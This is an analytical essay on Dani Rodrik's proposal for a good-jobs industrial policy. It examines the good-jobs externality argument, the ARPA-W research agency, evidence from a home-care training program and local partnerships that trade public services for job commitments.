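# Dani Rodrik's "An Industrial Policy for Good Jobs"

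## What Rodrik proposed and why he put good jobs first

*An Industrial Policy for Good Jobs* is a policy proposal by Dani Rodrik, an economist at Harvard's Kennedy School known for his work on globalization and economic development. The Hamilton Project, a Brookings Institution program that publishes policy ideas by outside economists, released it in September 2022. Industrial policy means government action to change which economic activities a country pursues and how productive they are. Governments have mostly used it to build up manufacturing, advance technology or strengthen defense. Rodrik proposes that the United States also use it to increase the number of good jobs, most of them in services.

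Rodrik proposes two programs. A new federal research agency, ARPA-W (the W stands for workers), would fund technology that makes people with ordinary skills more capable instead of replacing them. Federally funded local partnerships would offer firms public services, such as customized training, in exchange for commitments to create good jobs.

Weeks before the paper appeared, President Biden signed two industrial policy laws: the CHIPS and Science Act, with about $52 billion for the semiconductor industry, and the Inflation Reduction Act, with large subsidies for clean energy. Rodrik accepted the laws' aims, but their backers expected good jobs to follow as a by-product, and he saw little reason to count on that. He also thought his own two programs would not be enough without stronger bargaining power for workers, a solid safety net and a tight labor market.

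### What makes a job good

Rodrik defines a good job as one that offers a middle-class living standard, adequate benefits, some autonomy, economic security and a career ladder. He expects each community to settle the details and revise them, and he lists measures it could borrow. Jewish Vocational Service, a workforce agency in Boston, has kept an index since 2017 that combines wages, benefits, predictable schedules, access to promotion and a supportive workplace. Gallup asked workers in 2020 how satisfied they were with ten aspects of their work, and concluded from their answers that fewer than half had good jobs. Workers typically cared more about other aspects of their jobs than about pay, even in the lowest-earning fifth. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, uses statistics on earnings, job security and working conditions, and the United States does worse on these than Germany,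 Denmark or Australia.

Such measures can give different results for the same job. A warehouse job with rising pay and constant electronic monitoring would score better on earnings than on a survey about autonomy, so the choice of measure partly determines which employers a program rewards.

Rodrik holds that good jobs, however they are measured, require high labor productivity, or output per worker. Bargaining can change how a firm divides its surplus between owners and staff, but a firm that produces little per worker has little to divide. He therefore turns to industrial policy, which usually aims to raise productivity.

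### From scarce jobs to government action

Rodrik's argument starts from a shortage of good jobs. Between 1980 and 2019, middle-paid occupations such as factory, office and sales work shrank as a share of American employment, while low-paid and high-paid occupations grew, a pattern economists call job polarization. Rodrik blames automation, foreign competition and technology that favored educated workers. The share of American pretax income going to people between the 30th and 70th percentiles has also shrunk, more sharply than in France, Germany or Sweden.

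Rodrik's next premise is that the scarcity of good jobs harms whole communities. Much of the evidence comes from the economists David Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson, who studied the surge of Chinese imports into the United States, known as the "China shock", by comparing communities according to how heavily local industries competed with those imports. Where competition was heaviest, more young men were neither working nor in school, more men died from drug and alcohol abuse, HIV/AIDS and homicide, and more children lived in poverty or in single-parent homes.

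Voting changed as well. In a 2017 study with Kaveh Majlesi, the same three economists found that districts where import competition rose more sharply were less likely to elect a moderate to Congress in 2010. They also estimated that if Chinese import penetration had grown half as much between 2002 and 2014, Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin would have chosen the Democrat in the 2016 presidential election. That estimate depends on many assumptions, and Rodrik says only that the shock may have decided the result.

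Employers bear few of these costs. A firm that closes a plant does not pay for the town's addiction clinics, and a firm that opens a plant is not paid for the crime this prevents. These are externalities, which are costs or benefits that one party's actions create for others, with no payment either way. Rodrik calls the unpaid benefit of a good job a good-jobs externality. Because employers earn nothing from it, they create fewer good jobs than would be best for society.

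The textbook remedy is a Pigovian subsidy, which pays a firm the difference between society's gain from an activity and the firm's own. Rodrik accepts it where officials know how large the externality is and how firms will respond. He thinks they know neither for good jobs, so he prefers negotiated help. He also draws on an older justification for industrial policy, coordination failure, in which several investments would be profitable together but none would be profitable alone. A company will not open where it cannot find trained workers and suppliers, and nobody trains the workers or supplies the parts until the company opens. A government can solve this problem by getting everyone to act at the same time, in principle without a subsidy.

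Rodrik and Stantcheva (2021), in *Fixing capitalism's good jobs problem*, sorted remedies for inequality by the stage at which they act. Education acts before people start work, while taxes and transfers act after they have earned their income. The traditional welfare state relies on these two stages and assumes that anyone with the right skills will find a good middle-class job. But if firms are not creating such jobs, training prepares people for vacancies that do not exist. This is the case for intervening in production itself, where firms decide whom to hire and which technology to buy.

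### Bad jobs or no jobs?

This argument has a gap because Rodrik's claim is about the effects of bad jobs, but the China-shock studies measure the effects of job losses. A cashier with low pay and unpredictable hours still has a job, so comparing towns that lost work with towns that kept it does not show how much the cashier's poor conditions harm the neighbors.

The studies are still relevant because the factory jobs that imports destroyed were often the best available to people without a degree. The hardest-hit places therefore lost good jobs in particular, and worse jobs may have replaced some of them. But the research design cannot separate the harm of having no work from the harm of having worse work. To do that, researchers would need to compare places with similar employment rates but different job quality.

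The only estimate Rodrik gives for the size of the externality has the same limitation. It is in an endnote and comes from a 2018 study by Austin, Glaeser and Summers, *Jobs for the Heartland*. As Rodrik reports it, they counted three costs that a person out of work imposes on others: the cost to the public budget through taxes and benefits, the burden on the family, and the tendency of nonemployment to spread through a community. Together these come to between 0.21 and 0.36 times a low-income worker's wage, or $6,300 to $10,800 a year on a wage of $30,000.

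As a Pigovian subsidy, the sum is roughly the most a government should pay each year to move someone from no job into a $30,000 job. Rodrik notes that the right amount would be somewhat lower, because the taxes that fund the subsidy also do damage. The sum does not show how much to pay for turning a $30,000 job into a $45,000 one. Part of the benefit would presumably carry over, because better-paid workers pay more tax and draw fewer benefits, but it is unclear whether the family and community effects would too.

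Austin and colleagues drew a different policy conclusion from their own work. They suggested subsidizing employment of any kind in places where many people are out of work, for example through a larger Earned Income Tax Credit, which tops up low earnings. Bartik (2024) also ties crime, substance abuse and family trouble to low local employment. If most of the harm comes from not working, an ordinary job prevents most of it, and a program limited to good jobs could do less good per dollar than one that supports jobs of any kind.

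Rodrik's later work still does not show that bad jobs, as distinct from job loss, harm society. In December 2025 slides for his book *Shared Prosperity in a Fractured World*, Rodrik (2025) again listed crime, broken families, early death and support for authoritarian populists as consequences of job loss. He also argued that work brings esteem and social recognition, which money cannot replace, and it seems reasonable to think that a dead-end job brings less of both. That makes a good-jobs externality plausible, but nobody in this exchange has measured one.

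### Why services

Manufacturing's share of American jobs fell from more than a third during the Second World War to less than 9 percent by 2022, though its share of real output hardly changed. Since 1979, goods-producing industries have lost about 4 million jobs, while services have gained 59 million.

To see whether better policy could reverse this, Rodrik looks at eight economies, several of which Americans often hold up as models: China, Japan, Malaysia, Mexico, Singapore, South Korea, Taiwan and Turkey. Some of them raised manufacturing's share of real output a good deal, but its share of jobs fell noticeably in all eight. In South Korea, the output share rose from 20 to 29 percent while the employment share fell from 26 to 17 percent. Those shares imply that output per manufacturing worker rose from about three-quarters of the economy-wide average to about 1.7 times the average. According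 to Rodrik's 2025 slides, China has lost 31 million manufacturing workers since 2011.

The same slides show where Americans will probably work instead. Of the ten occupations that the Bureau of Labor Statistics expects to be largest in 2034, eight require no college degree, and their median pay in 2024 ran from about $30,000 to $43,000. The largest, home health and personal care aides, is expected to grow from 4.3 million to 5.1 million workers and had a median wage of $34,900. A good-jobs policy that leaves out these occupations will miss most of the workers it is meant to help.

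But the case for manufacturing also includes benefits beyond the jobs it provides directly. Factories do an outsized share of research, and what they learn can spread to suppliers and other industries. At the proposal's launch (transcribed by the Brookings Institution as *Reimagining Industrial Policy for the Service and Tech Sectors*, 2022), Erica Fuchs, a professor of engineering and public policy at Carnegie Mellon, said that the country need not choose between security and jobs, because some investments in critical technologies advance both. Rodrik himself published a column, "The Manufacturing Imperative," about fifteen years ago. In *How I Became a Manufacturing Skeptic* (2026), he explains that he came to see broad industrialization as less feasible but no less desirable. One of his examples is Mexico, whose manufactured exports have grown more than tenfold since it joined the North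 American Free Trade Agreement in 1994, while its economy as a whole has done dismally.

Rodrik (2026) answered the spillover argument two months later in *The Quiet Revolution in Services*. He argues that export factories now import most of their parts and machinery, so little of what they learn reaches local suppliers. Modern service firms may pass on more. The Colombian discount chains D1 and Ara buy almost everything locally, from hundreds of suppliers, and push them to improve packaging and quality control. This is a good reply for assembly plants in developing countries, but it is less convincing for an American chip or machine-tool industry, which may well have engineers and suppliers nearby.

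### Whether productivity would cut service jobs too

Rodrik gave up on factories as a source of jobs because they shed workers as they grow more productive. He wants to make services more productive, but they might then shed workers too. Luigi Zingales, an economist at the University of Chicago, raised this objection with him in the Capitalisn't podcast episode *Can We Build a Middle Class Without Factories?* (2026). Zingales said that Blockbuster employed a lot of people to rent out films, while Netflix delivers them with almost no employees.

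Suppose output per worker in some service rises by 20 percent and labor is the only cost. The answer then depends on who gets the gain and on the elasticity of demand, which is the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by 1 percent.

| Who gets the gain | Demand elasticity | Price | Sales | Jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customers | 0.5 | −17% | +10% | −9% |
| Customers | 1.5 | −17% | +31% | +10% |
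| Workers, through 20% higher wages | any | no change | no change | −17% |
| Both, with wages up 10% | 1.5 | −8% | +14% | −5% |

If the whole productivity gain goes into lower prices, jobs grow only where customers respond by buying much more. If it all goes into wages, prices and sales don't change, and five workers now do what six did before. Splitting the gain is awkward for Rodrik, who wants both better pay and plenty of jobs. Even with a price elasticity of demand of 1.5, a 10 percent raise leaves too small a price cut to keep employment from falling. Keeping every job would require an elasticity of about 2.1.

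In the 2022 proposal, Rodrik grants that higher sales in manufacturing could in theory make up for the labor saved, but he notes that this does not seem to have happened in any country. He never applies the same test to services.

On the podcast, Rodrik replied that manufacturing is no alternative, so anyone who rejects the services strategy has only pessimism left. That may be true, but it does not answer Zingales, and Rodrik did not claim that demand would absorb the workers. His other recent writing comes closer to an answer. In the July 2026 column, he describes a circle, mainly in developing countries, in which a growing middle class buys more and better services, which raises the incomes of the people who provide them. Demand then grows because customers are richer, and price elasticity matters less. In September, he added that the Colombian chains had raised formal employment in farming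 and manufacturing without reducing overall employment. Both points support his case, though neither comes from a country like the United States.

A month after the proposal, in Project Syndicate's *Why Services Need an Industrial Policy*, Rodrik conceded that raising productivity in services is notoriously difficult. He has since become more hopeful. According to his September 2026 figures, American output per worker rose 3 percent a year in food service from 2000 to 2024, 2.9 percent in retail and 4.4 percent in wholesale trade, compared with 0.2 percent in manufacturing. At 3 percent a year, output per worker doubles over that period. But employment appears to be growing in restaurants and shrinking in shops, despite their similar productivity growth. The Bureau of Labor Statistics projects 6 percent more fast-food and counter workers by 2034 and 10 percent fewer cashiers.

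On the podcast, Rodrik said that manufacturing loses jobs because it is becoming so productive. That explanation fits South Korea, but by the same figures, US manufacturing productivity grew only 0.2 percent a year, or about 5 percent in 24 years, which is far too little to explain the loss of factory jobs in that time. Imports and weak demand for American goods probably explain more of the US losses since 2000. If so, the parallel between factories and services is weaker than either Rodrik or Zingales assumed.

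Long-term care looks like Rodrik's best case. If aides with better tools and training take on more medical tasks, they can become more productive by improving care and reducing hospital stays, without looking after more people. Public insurers could then afford higher pay without cutting the number of aides. The obstacle, as Rodrik told Zingales, is that the savings go to other parts of the health system rather than to the company that employs the aides. Someone has to transfer that money to the employer.

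Higher productivity does not guarantee higher pay. Rodrik points to Uber drivers and Amazon warehouse workers, whose wages and conditions have seen no major improvement despite large productivity gains. He says competition policy, regulation and a stronger voice for workers will matter as much in services as they once did in factories. Mary Kay Henry, then president of the Service Employees International Union, made a similar point at the 2022 launch, saying bargaining power was necessary but not sufficient.

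### The Commerce Secretary's response

Gina Raimondo, then Secretary of Commerce and leader of the CHIPS program, also spoke at the launch on 28 September 2022. Her remarks bear more on the politics of the proposal than on its economics. She said the CHIPS Act had passed in large part because of the national security argument, which care lacked. She called it a huge mistake that Congress had found trillions of dollars to spend but nothing for pre-kindergarten, paid leave or the care economy. Members had told her they could not support "social programs", and the money would also have required tax increases. She wanted to present care as an investment in the workforce and in competitiveness. She also made a security argument, that inequality feeds political division and division weakens the country, but acknowledged that the link was less direct.

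She was more hopeful about factories than Rodrik was. She predicted a "renaissance in advanced manufacturing" with more factory jobs, and planned to attach conditions on pay and training to the subsidies. Rodrik, speaking later in the program, called such measures a very blunt instrument for creating jobs. The evidence so far favors his view. Companies built new semiconductor plants, but as Rodrik pointed out in February 2026, manufacturing's share of employment kept falling under Biden and has continued to fall under Trump's tariffs.

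The moderator, Alex Burns of *Politico*, asked Raimondo how many research agencies like the one Rodrik proposed the government needed before people wondered why the private market was not doing the work. She said she was not familiar with that exact proposal, but that after decades of disinvestment the country might need a few "one time emergency big infusions".

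## A federal research agency for technology that helps workers

Rodrik also proposes an agency called ARPA-W because he expects programs that help firms create good jobs to achieve little if new technology keeps displacing people with middling skills and education. The agency would copy the methods of the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which has funded military research since the late 1950s.

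Rodrik's premise is that societies choose the direction of technological change, meaning whether new technology tends to replace workers or make them more capable. He calls the conventional account one-sided. In that account, technology requires more and more skill, and workers have to keep up through education and retraining. He credits the opposing view to the British economist Anthony Atkinson, who argued in 2015 that firms and innovators should not decide the direction alone, and to Daron Acemoglu of MIT, who has since developed the argument. Rodrik and Stantcheva had already made labor-friendly innovation one of the four parts of their 2021 strategy for good jobs.

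### What steers technology

Rodrik lists six influences on the direction of technology. The most direct is public research funding. DARPA promotes defense technology and the much smaller ARPA-E promotes clean energy, but no agency does the same for technology that complements workers. Among private funders, venture capitalists want fairly quick returns, so they may pass over inventions that take a long time to pay off or that mostly benefit society at large.

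Taxes also encourage firms to replace workers with machines. Most rich countries tax wages and subsidize equipment, for example through generous write-offs. Suppose a worker can do a job for $50,000 a year and a machine can do it for $54,000. If taxes add 15 percent to the cost of the worker and tax breaks take 5 percent off the machine, the firm compares $57,500 with $51,300 and buys the machine, even though it costs more before taxes and tax breaks. Competition from low-wage countries gives firms in rich countries another reason to save labor.

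The remaining two influences are social. Innovators share ideas about what is worth inventing, and Rodrik suspects groupthink, since a few firms in a few cities such as San Francisco, Boston and New York control much of the venture capital. He hopes these norms can change, as attitudes to the environment have. Workers' bargaining power also matters, because managers who need their staff's consent will choose and introduce machines differently. Workers may use that power to block useful inventions, but they may also stop what Acemoglu, Andrea Manera and Pascual Restrepo call "so-so technologies", which replace people without raising productivity much. According to the Brookings Institution's transcript of the launch, Rodrik pointed to Germany, where workers have a formal say in how companies are run. He said studies show that firms there adopt automation differently.

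The list is a good argument that policy can affect the direction of technology, but a weaker argument for a research agency. ARPA-W would change public research funding and might make up for some of what venture capital neglects, but it would leave taxes, trade and bargaining power as they are. A clinic that buys a diagnostic tool for its nurses can use it to treat patients better or to employ fewer nurses. If the tax code rewards the clinic for cutting staff, public funding for the tool's development won't change that.

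### How the agency would run its projects

DARPA hires program directors from universities, industry and other parts of government for renewable terms of three to five years. According to Rodrik, it picks them largely for their potential to give direction to a new field. A director works out a program's goals with scientists and businesses. If the agency approves the program, it funds projects over several years, many of them run by partnerships of organizations.

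The director and each research team agree on precise milestones, which both sides treat as provisional. In a large proportion of projects they later change or drop some of them, because the research has taken a different turn. The team reports every quarter, and the agency rates the project:

- Green means that the project is on track.
- Yellow means that it has missed a milestone but should recover.
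- Red means that it has missed a critical milestone and may fail.

A project rated red gets site visits, calls and written analyses of what went wrong. If it still does not recover, the director sends an "at risk" letter, usually three to six months before ending the project. Projects with especially promising results can get more money.

The ARPA model suits research whose outcome nobody can predict. Officials do not have to pick the right projects at the start, as long as they notice the failing ones and stop paying for them. Rodrik also cites a 2018 paper by Pierre Azoulay, Erica Fuchs and two colleagues, who say the model works best with a clear mission, a young technology that more research could improve a great deal, and a market that does a poor job of getting ideas developed. Rodrik thinks ARPA-W meets these conditions.

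The mission seems to be the doubtful part of the ARPA-W proposal. DARPA can fly a prototype aircraft and see whether radar detects it. ARPA-W could find out within months whether a device lets home-care aides measure blood pressure accurately, but the effect on jobs would appear only after employers had bought the device and reorganized work around it. That could be years after the last quarterly report, so a project might be rated on track in every report and still end up displacing people.

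DARPA can sell to the armed forces, whereas ARPA-W would depend on thousands of employers who each have their own reasons for buying a tool. Rodrik suggests demonstration projects and local technology extension services to help employers adopt what the agency develops. He does not give the agency a budget or say which department would house it, and he leaves its numerical targets "yet to be developed".

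### Choosing labor-friendly projects

Rodrik offers an initial checklist instead of targets. The agency might favor technologies that improve what workers with mid-level skills can do, widen the range of tasks they can perform, help them tailor a service to each customer, and raise the labor share. The general aim is for technology to let workers do things they cannot do now instead of taking over what they already do.

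His examples come mostly from a 2018 paper by Acemoglu and Restrepo. Software that adapts lessons to each student could create more specialized work for teachers. AI tools could let nurses and other medical staff make diagnoses and give treatments that now require a physician. In factories, augmented reality could help people do precision work alongside robots instead of being replaced by them. A tool can complement some workers and replace others, as in the medical example, where nurses would gain tasks that physicians lose. Rodrik would presumably accept this because he wants to help the middle of the labor market, but an agency would have to decide which workers to help.

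The agency would also have to predict how employers will use the technology it funds. At the launch, Rodrik contrasted technology a retailer might buy to track its staff closely with tools that give them real-time information and more freedom to act on it, but a single handheld device could do both.

Rodrik says it is often easy to tell technology that replaces workers from technology that complements them, and gives carmakers as an example. In 2016 Elon Musk set out to build Tesla's Model 3 in a factory that would run almost without people, at speeds too dangerous for anyone to work nearby. The plan failed, and Musk had to improvise a new factory around human workers. He conceded on Twitter that excessive automation had been a mistake. BMW and Mercedes planned their automation around people, using lightweight robots that need no barrier between them and the workers. BMW says combining robots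 and workers lets it build several models in small batches, and Mercedes workers customize S-class sedans using handheld tablets.

The comparison suggests that using robots beside workers can be the better way to build cars, at least with the robots of the 2010s. It gives weaker support to the case for ARPA-W, because BMW and Mercedes made that choice for commercial reasons and without a new federal agency. Rodrik instead needs examples of labor-friendly technology that would benefit society but that firms have failed to develop. His theory of good-jobs externalities predicts that such examples exist.

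### The labor share as a yardstick

The labor share is the part of the value a firm or industry adds that goes to workers as pay. Rodrik takes the idea of using this measure from Acemoglu, who argued in 2021 that the government needs a way to tell technologies that automate work from those that create new tasks for people before it funds the research. Acemoglu's work with Restrepo indicates that automation lowers the labor share and new tasks raise it, so policy could support technologies that tend to raise it.

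A higher share does not always mean that workers are better off, however. Suppose a firm with three workers can adopt one of three tools:

| | Value added | Total pay | Labor share | Workers | Pay per worker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | $100 | $60 | 60% | 3 | $20 |
| Tool A | $150 | $75 | 50% | 3 | $25 |
| Tool B | $110 | $69 | 63% | 3 | $23 |
| Tool C | $120 | $78 | 65% | 2 | $39 |

An official who ranked the tools by labor share would choose C, which eliminates one job in three, and reject A, which keeps every job and raises pay by 25 percent, because A's owners gain even more than its workers do. That choice is wrong for a program meant to create good jobs, though someone concerned mainly with how income is divided between labor and capital might accept it.

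Acemoglu called the measure only "one promising avenue", and Rodrik includes it as one of four items on his checklist, so neither would rely on it alone. An agency that also tracked the number of jobs and pay per worker would avoid both mistakes in the table. The agency would still have trouble with home care, where the savings go to other parts of the health system.

### Home care as the main case

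Rodrik's most detailed example is long-term care, especially the aides who work in people's homes. Most are women, and a disproportionate number are people of color. An aging population needs more of them, but low pay and poor conditions deter people from the job. Rodrik draws on the work of Paul Osterman, an MIT economist who links the low pay to limits on what aides are allowed to do. They often aren't allowed to change a bandage or give eye drops, and others in health care don't treat them as members of the care team. Both problems make it hard to raise aides' productivity enough to pay for better wages.

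Osterman describes three remedies. The government could impose standards such as a higher minimum wage. Medicaid and Medicare, the public insurers for poor and older Americans, could pay more for care and hope that employers pass the money on. The third remedy, which Rodrik considers the most reliable, is to make aides more productive. Osterman's model for this is the Japanese car industry, which made factories more productive partly by investing in workers' skills, giving them more discretion and making them responsible for quality. An aide with the right training and a digital tool might record a client's condition every day and alert a nurse before a small problem puts the client in the hospital. Osterman also expects less burnout and turnover among aides.

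Christine Bishop's research on nursing homes, which Rodrik cites, suggests that workers take on new responsibilities more willingly when they already feel well paid and respected. If so, some of the pay increases would have to come before the savings that are supposed to fund them. States also largely decide which medical tasks an aide may perform, so even with a new device, an aide could not give eye drops where the rules forbid it. ARPA-W could at most produce evidence that persuades a state to change its rules.

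At the launch, the union president Mary Kay Henry described an apparently successful trial. According to the Brookings Institution transcript, she said that a grant under the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 health insurance law, had given 75,000 home-care workers in Los Angeles access to technology for two years. They used iPads to send readings such as weight and blood pressure to the client's doctor, and could send them in nine languages. She said hospital costs fell by 35 percent, but the iPads "went away" when the grant ended.

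Henry did not name the project, but the funding, the union and the place match a grant profiled in *Health Care Innovation Awards* by CMS, the federal agency that runs Medicare and Medicaid. The $11.8 million went to the California Long-Term Care Education Center, which home-care workers in Henry's union had founded. In about 62 hours of classes over 17 weeks, the center taught aides to lift people safely, record vital signs, recognize common diseases and communicate with doctors. CMS lists a goal of cutting emergency room visits, and hospital admissions that begin in the emergency room, by 23 percent.

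If this is the project Henry meant, the official evaluation does not support her figures. Ahn, Anderson and colleagues (2017), in *HCIA Complex/High-Risk Patient Targeting*, counted 6,598 pairs of workers and clients, less than a tenth of her 75,000. They evaluated a training program and mention Nook tablets as a way to fill in surveys. If some workers also had iPads, the results cannot show what the iPads contributed.

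The evaluators estimated the effect on costs by comparing 1,020 Medicare clients of trained workers with 1,020 similar people whose workers had not taken the course. Relative to that group, costs rose by $1,175 per person per quarter, and hospital stays showed no statistically significant change. In the second year after enrollment, however, costs were $1,522 a quarter lower and there were fewer emergency visits. Ahn and colleagues concluded that people who stayed in the program for more than a year benefited substantially.

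The second-year saving of $1,522 may explain Henry's 35 percent. In the year before the program, the clients cost Medicare about $4,460 a quarter, and the saving is 34 percent of that. But the figure covers all Medicare costs, not only hospital care. It comes from just 268 people, and the evaluators' range is about $110 to $2,930. They singled out the second year after noticing the improvement there, which makes a chance result more likely. The result justifies a larger trial, but it is weak evidence that the program saves money.

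An earlier pilot shows how easily such projects can look more effective than they are. In 2012 a network of Los Angeles clinics tried a similar approach, with instructors from the same center, on 97 pairs of workers and clients. *Innovations in Home Care* reports that the group's hospital admissions fell from 4.3 to 2.0 a month and its emergency visits from 7 to 3.3. But the pilot had no comparison group, and people who are unusually ill when they join a program often improve without it. When the evaluators of the larger project added a comparison group, the overall drop in hospital use disappeared. An ARPA-W that judged its projects by before-and-after figures would probably fund many that do not work.

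Henry's complaint about what happened after the grant is more convincing. The California Long-Term Care Education Center (2015) asked the state for $239 million to train more than 81,000 workers over five years. By the time of the evaluation, it was planning three courses in Los Angeles and looking for foundation funding. According to Ahn and colleagues, its plan to expand had met political resistance to mandatory training. Medicaid and Medicare are the obvious buyers of better home care, but neither had committed to funding the program permanently.

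CMS did not list pay among the project's goals either, although nearly all the workers the evaluators surveyed earned between $8.00 and $12.20 an hour.

### What became of ARPA-W

When the proposal appeared, Congress seemed willing to create such agencies. Rodrik pointed to ARPA-H, which the government had set up for health research in March 2022. But no bill, budget or federal agency appears to have taken up ARPA-W since then.

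An earlier proposal with a similar name was more specific about the agency's budget and its place in government. Flynn and Prabhakar (2021), in *How government innovation could help America's workers*, called for an "ARPA-L" inside the Labor Department. Maria Flynn heads JFF, a workforce organization, and Arati Prabhakar is a former director of DARPA. Their agency would develop faster and cheaper ways to learn skills and earn credentials, as well as tools that use current hiring data to guide people to new jobs. The Federation of American Scientists' *Creating an Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA-L) for the Department of Labor* put the cost at $100 million a year for five years.

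ARPA-L would help workers adapt to the labor market, while ARPA-W would try to change the technology that shapes it. If a robot took over a warehouse job, ARPA-L could help the person who lost it find and train for another. ARPA-W would have tried to get a robot built that helped workers instead of replacing them. ARPA-L would be easier to evaluate, because researchers could compare the later earnings of people who did and did not use its tools, but it would do less about the shortage of good jobs.

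Later proposals about AI repeat parts of ARPA-W. The Hamilton Project's *Building pro-worker AI* (2026) recommends grants and DARPA-style prize competitions to steer some AI development in workers' favor. It also recommends bringing the taxes on hiring and training workers closer to those on equipment and software, which would reduce a bias that a research agency cannot remove. The economist Joshua Gans thinks the idea of steering AI this way contradicts itself. AEI's *The Mirage of "Pro-Worker AI" via Public Policy* (2026) is about his critique.

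## Local programs that exchange public services for good jobs

Rodrik's second program would use local partnerships to exchange public services for good jobs. American states and cities now mostly offer companies tax breaks.

### The case against a flat subsidy

Rodrik objects to the simpler option of paying every employer a fixed subsidy for each good job and leaving the rest to the firms. He argues that officials know too little to set the right amount. This objection applies most to small service firms, whose needs vary widely.

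Rodrik's argument draws partly on a 1974 article by the economist Martin Weitzman, which compares prices and quantity targets as ways to regulate. A price, such as a tax or subsidy, limits what firms will spend on a goal but leaves the government unsure how much they will achieve, while a target fixes the amount but leaves the cost to firms uncertain. The better choice depends on whether an error in the amount or in the cost would do more damage.

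Suppose a county offers firms $8,000 for each good job they create and expects to get 400. If the jobs cost more to create than the county expected, firms may create only 200. If the county requires 400 instead, it gets them all, but the last ones may cost firms $12,000 each. The requirement is better if the community would start to decline badly with only 200 good jobs. The subsidy is better if each job is worth about $8,000 to the community no matter how many there are, because the requirement would make firms spend as much as $12,000 on a job worth $8,000.

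Rodrik suggests that having too few good jobs could be the worse mistake. The estimate he takes from Austin and colleagues doesn't settle this, because it gives a cost per person out of work and doesn't show whether the harm grows faster once enough jobs are lost. Weitzman's targets are also binding, while Rodrik's program is voluntary. A county that asks for 400 jobs and tolerates shortfalls may still end up with 200. So Weitzman's 1974 result gives a reason to doubt subsidies, but little reason to expect negotiated commitments to do better.

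Rodrik's argument about information is stronger. A restaurant may offer bad jobs because it can't find trained cooks, because it schedules shifts badly, or because the last bus leaves before closing time. Officials don't know which problem matters most, and the owner may not know either until someone tries to fix one. Negotiation might help them find out, which a fixed payment per job would not, and it would also let each community decide what counts as a good job and how many it can reasonably expect.

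### One firm's path through the program

Imagine a grocery chain with six stores and 300 workers, most of them part-time, whose shifts change every week.

Congress would pass a law that sets aside money and lays down general principles. Local groups would then compete for the money. A mayor might submit one bid, and a coalition of employers, a community college, a union and neighborhood groups might submit another. Rodrik considers worker and community organizations essential, partly because they would make it harder for firms to take over the program.

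The winning coalition announces a target, such as 1,000 good jobs within five years, and adopts a provisional definition of a good job. It also appoints a full-time official, similar to a DARPA program director, and provides a staff. Rodrik quotes an experienced practitioner: "We are at the center of everything, but control nothing." Other agencies control the training budgets, roads and business advice, so the official needs the backing of senior politicians.

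The grocer asks to take part. After a few meetings, the official offers a food-preparation course at the community college, advice on scheduling software and later bus service to two of its stores. Some local restaurants need the same skills, so they join the grocer's proposal. In return, the grocer promises to turn 60 part-time jobs into full-time ones with steady hours and better pay, and to add ten supervisor positions. The official might also ask the grocer to help local suppliers improve their management.

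Rodrik calls such conditions soft because both sides expect to revise them. Suppose the grocer has improved only 35 jobs after a year because the college cannot train enough bakers. The grocer reports the shortfall and its cause, the official expands the course, and they agree on a new target. The grocer would lose access to the services only if it failed to report, reported fraudulently, or kept falling short of results that similar firms had achieved.

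Comparing similar firms is a sensible way to tell bad luck from lack of effort, but a small town may have only one grocer. Exclusion also comes late, so a firm could make generous promises, use the services for two years and leave with a better-trained staff.

In December 2023, the economist Timothy Taylor described a partial remedy on his blog, Conversable Economist. He was discussing an essay in which Rodrik proposed similar "regional business bureaus". A group of employers brings the bureau one problem, such as a zoning rule or a congested intersection, and promises to hire if the bureau solves it. Ideally, this happens in small steps, so employers have to create the promised jobs before they ask for more help. Taylor doubted that ordinary industrial policy creates many well-paid jobs and agreed that creating them requires a separate policy. He did not offer evidence that the bureaus would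 work.

Another problem is that many service firms compete for the same local customers, while a factory can sell its extra output in other states. If the grocer grows, a rival across town may shrink, and the official could report 50 new jobs when the town has gained only ten. Counting improved jobs, as in the grocer's first promise, would reduce this error.

### From voluntary to compulsory

Rodrik wants the federal government to fund the local programs, run a national platform where they can share results, and coordinate its own training, credit and advice programs. Nobody now collects the local results systematically, and the federal programs usually handle one type of help at a time. The technology extension services meant to spread ARPA-W's inventions would also report back to the agency on what works. At the launch, Rodrik compared these services to the agricultural extension services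 that link farmers with land-grant colleges.

Rodrik and Charles Sabel, a legal scholar at Columbia, proposed a more ambitious plan in 2022. As Rodrik summarizes it, the plan has four steps:

1. The federal government makes good jobs a national priority and sets up a body to coordinate its agencies.
2. Agencies that already deal with matters such as vocational training set standards for jobs and revise them as they learn.
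3. Where no agency has authority, voluntary programs like the grocer's help firms become more productive.
4. If those programs succeed, the government gradually makes participation compulsory. The remaining firms must submit credible plans for more and better jobs, and those that persistently fail despite the available help may face penalties.

The last step deals with the problem that the worst employers can stay out of a voluntary program. But the volunteers' results may be a poor guide to what those employers can do, because firms that volunteer are probably better managed or have more to gain.

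According to the Brookings Institution's transcript of the launch, Rodrik warned that standards can be costly without higher productivity. In France, he said, a high minimum wage had made it hard for young, relatively unskilled people to find a first job. He still thought policy had to start with national standards, because they push firms to innovate, as climate rules have done in California.

### Evidence on tax breaks and services

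The strongest evidence for Rodrik's approach concerns the faults of the usual approach, business tax incentives. According to Tim Bartik, American governments, mostly state and local, spend more than $46 billion a year on these incentives and about $1 billion on customized training and business advice. Bartik finds that training and advice can cost much less than tax incentives per job actually created.

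Cailin Slattery and Owen Zidar, whom Rodrik also cites, found that the average discretionary subsidy was $160 million for 1,500 promised jobs, or about $107,000 per job. The true cost per job is higher if some of the jobs never appear or would have come anyway.

Rodrik also draws on a 2015 review by David Neumark and Helen Simpson. In it, they report that enterprise zones, which typically give tax breaks to every firm in an area, have a poor record of raising investment and employment. Subsidies do better when officials choose the recipients and check what those firms deliver. Neumark and Simpson suggest this may be partly because governments pay these subsidies only if firms meet their targets. Their review therefore supports the screening and monitoring in Rodrik's program, but not his preference for commitments that firms can renegotiate.

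Little of this evidence comes from ordinary services. The large subsidies usually go to manufacturers, technology companies and high-skill service businesses. Many of the local partnerships that Rodrik admires also involve manufacturers. In Greenville, South Carolina, for example, GE, BMW and Michelin send engineers to teach at a public elementary school. Rodrik said at the launch that one of the best local agencies, The Right Place in Grand Rapids, Michigan, spends about 80 percent of its effort on attracting and keeping multinational companies, with a heavy focus on manufacturing.

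Rodrik acknowledges that there is less experience with services. Studies he cites from Britain and Italy are somewhat encouraging, because subsidies there raised employment more in smaller firms, and most of the service firms he has in mind are small.

### Picking winners and dropping losers

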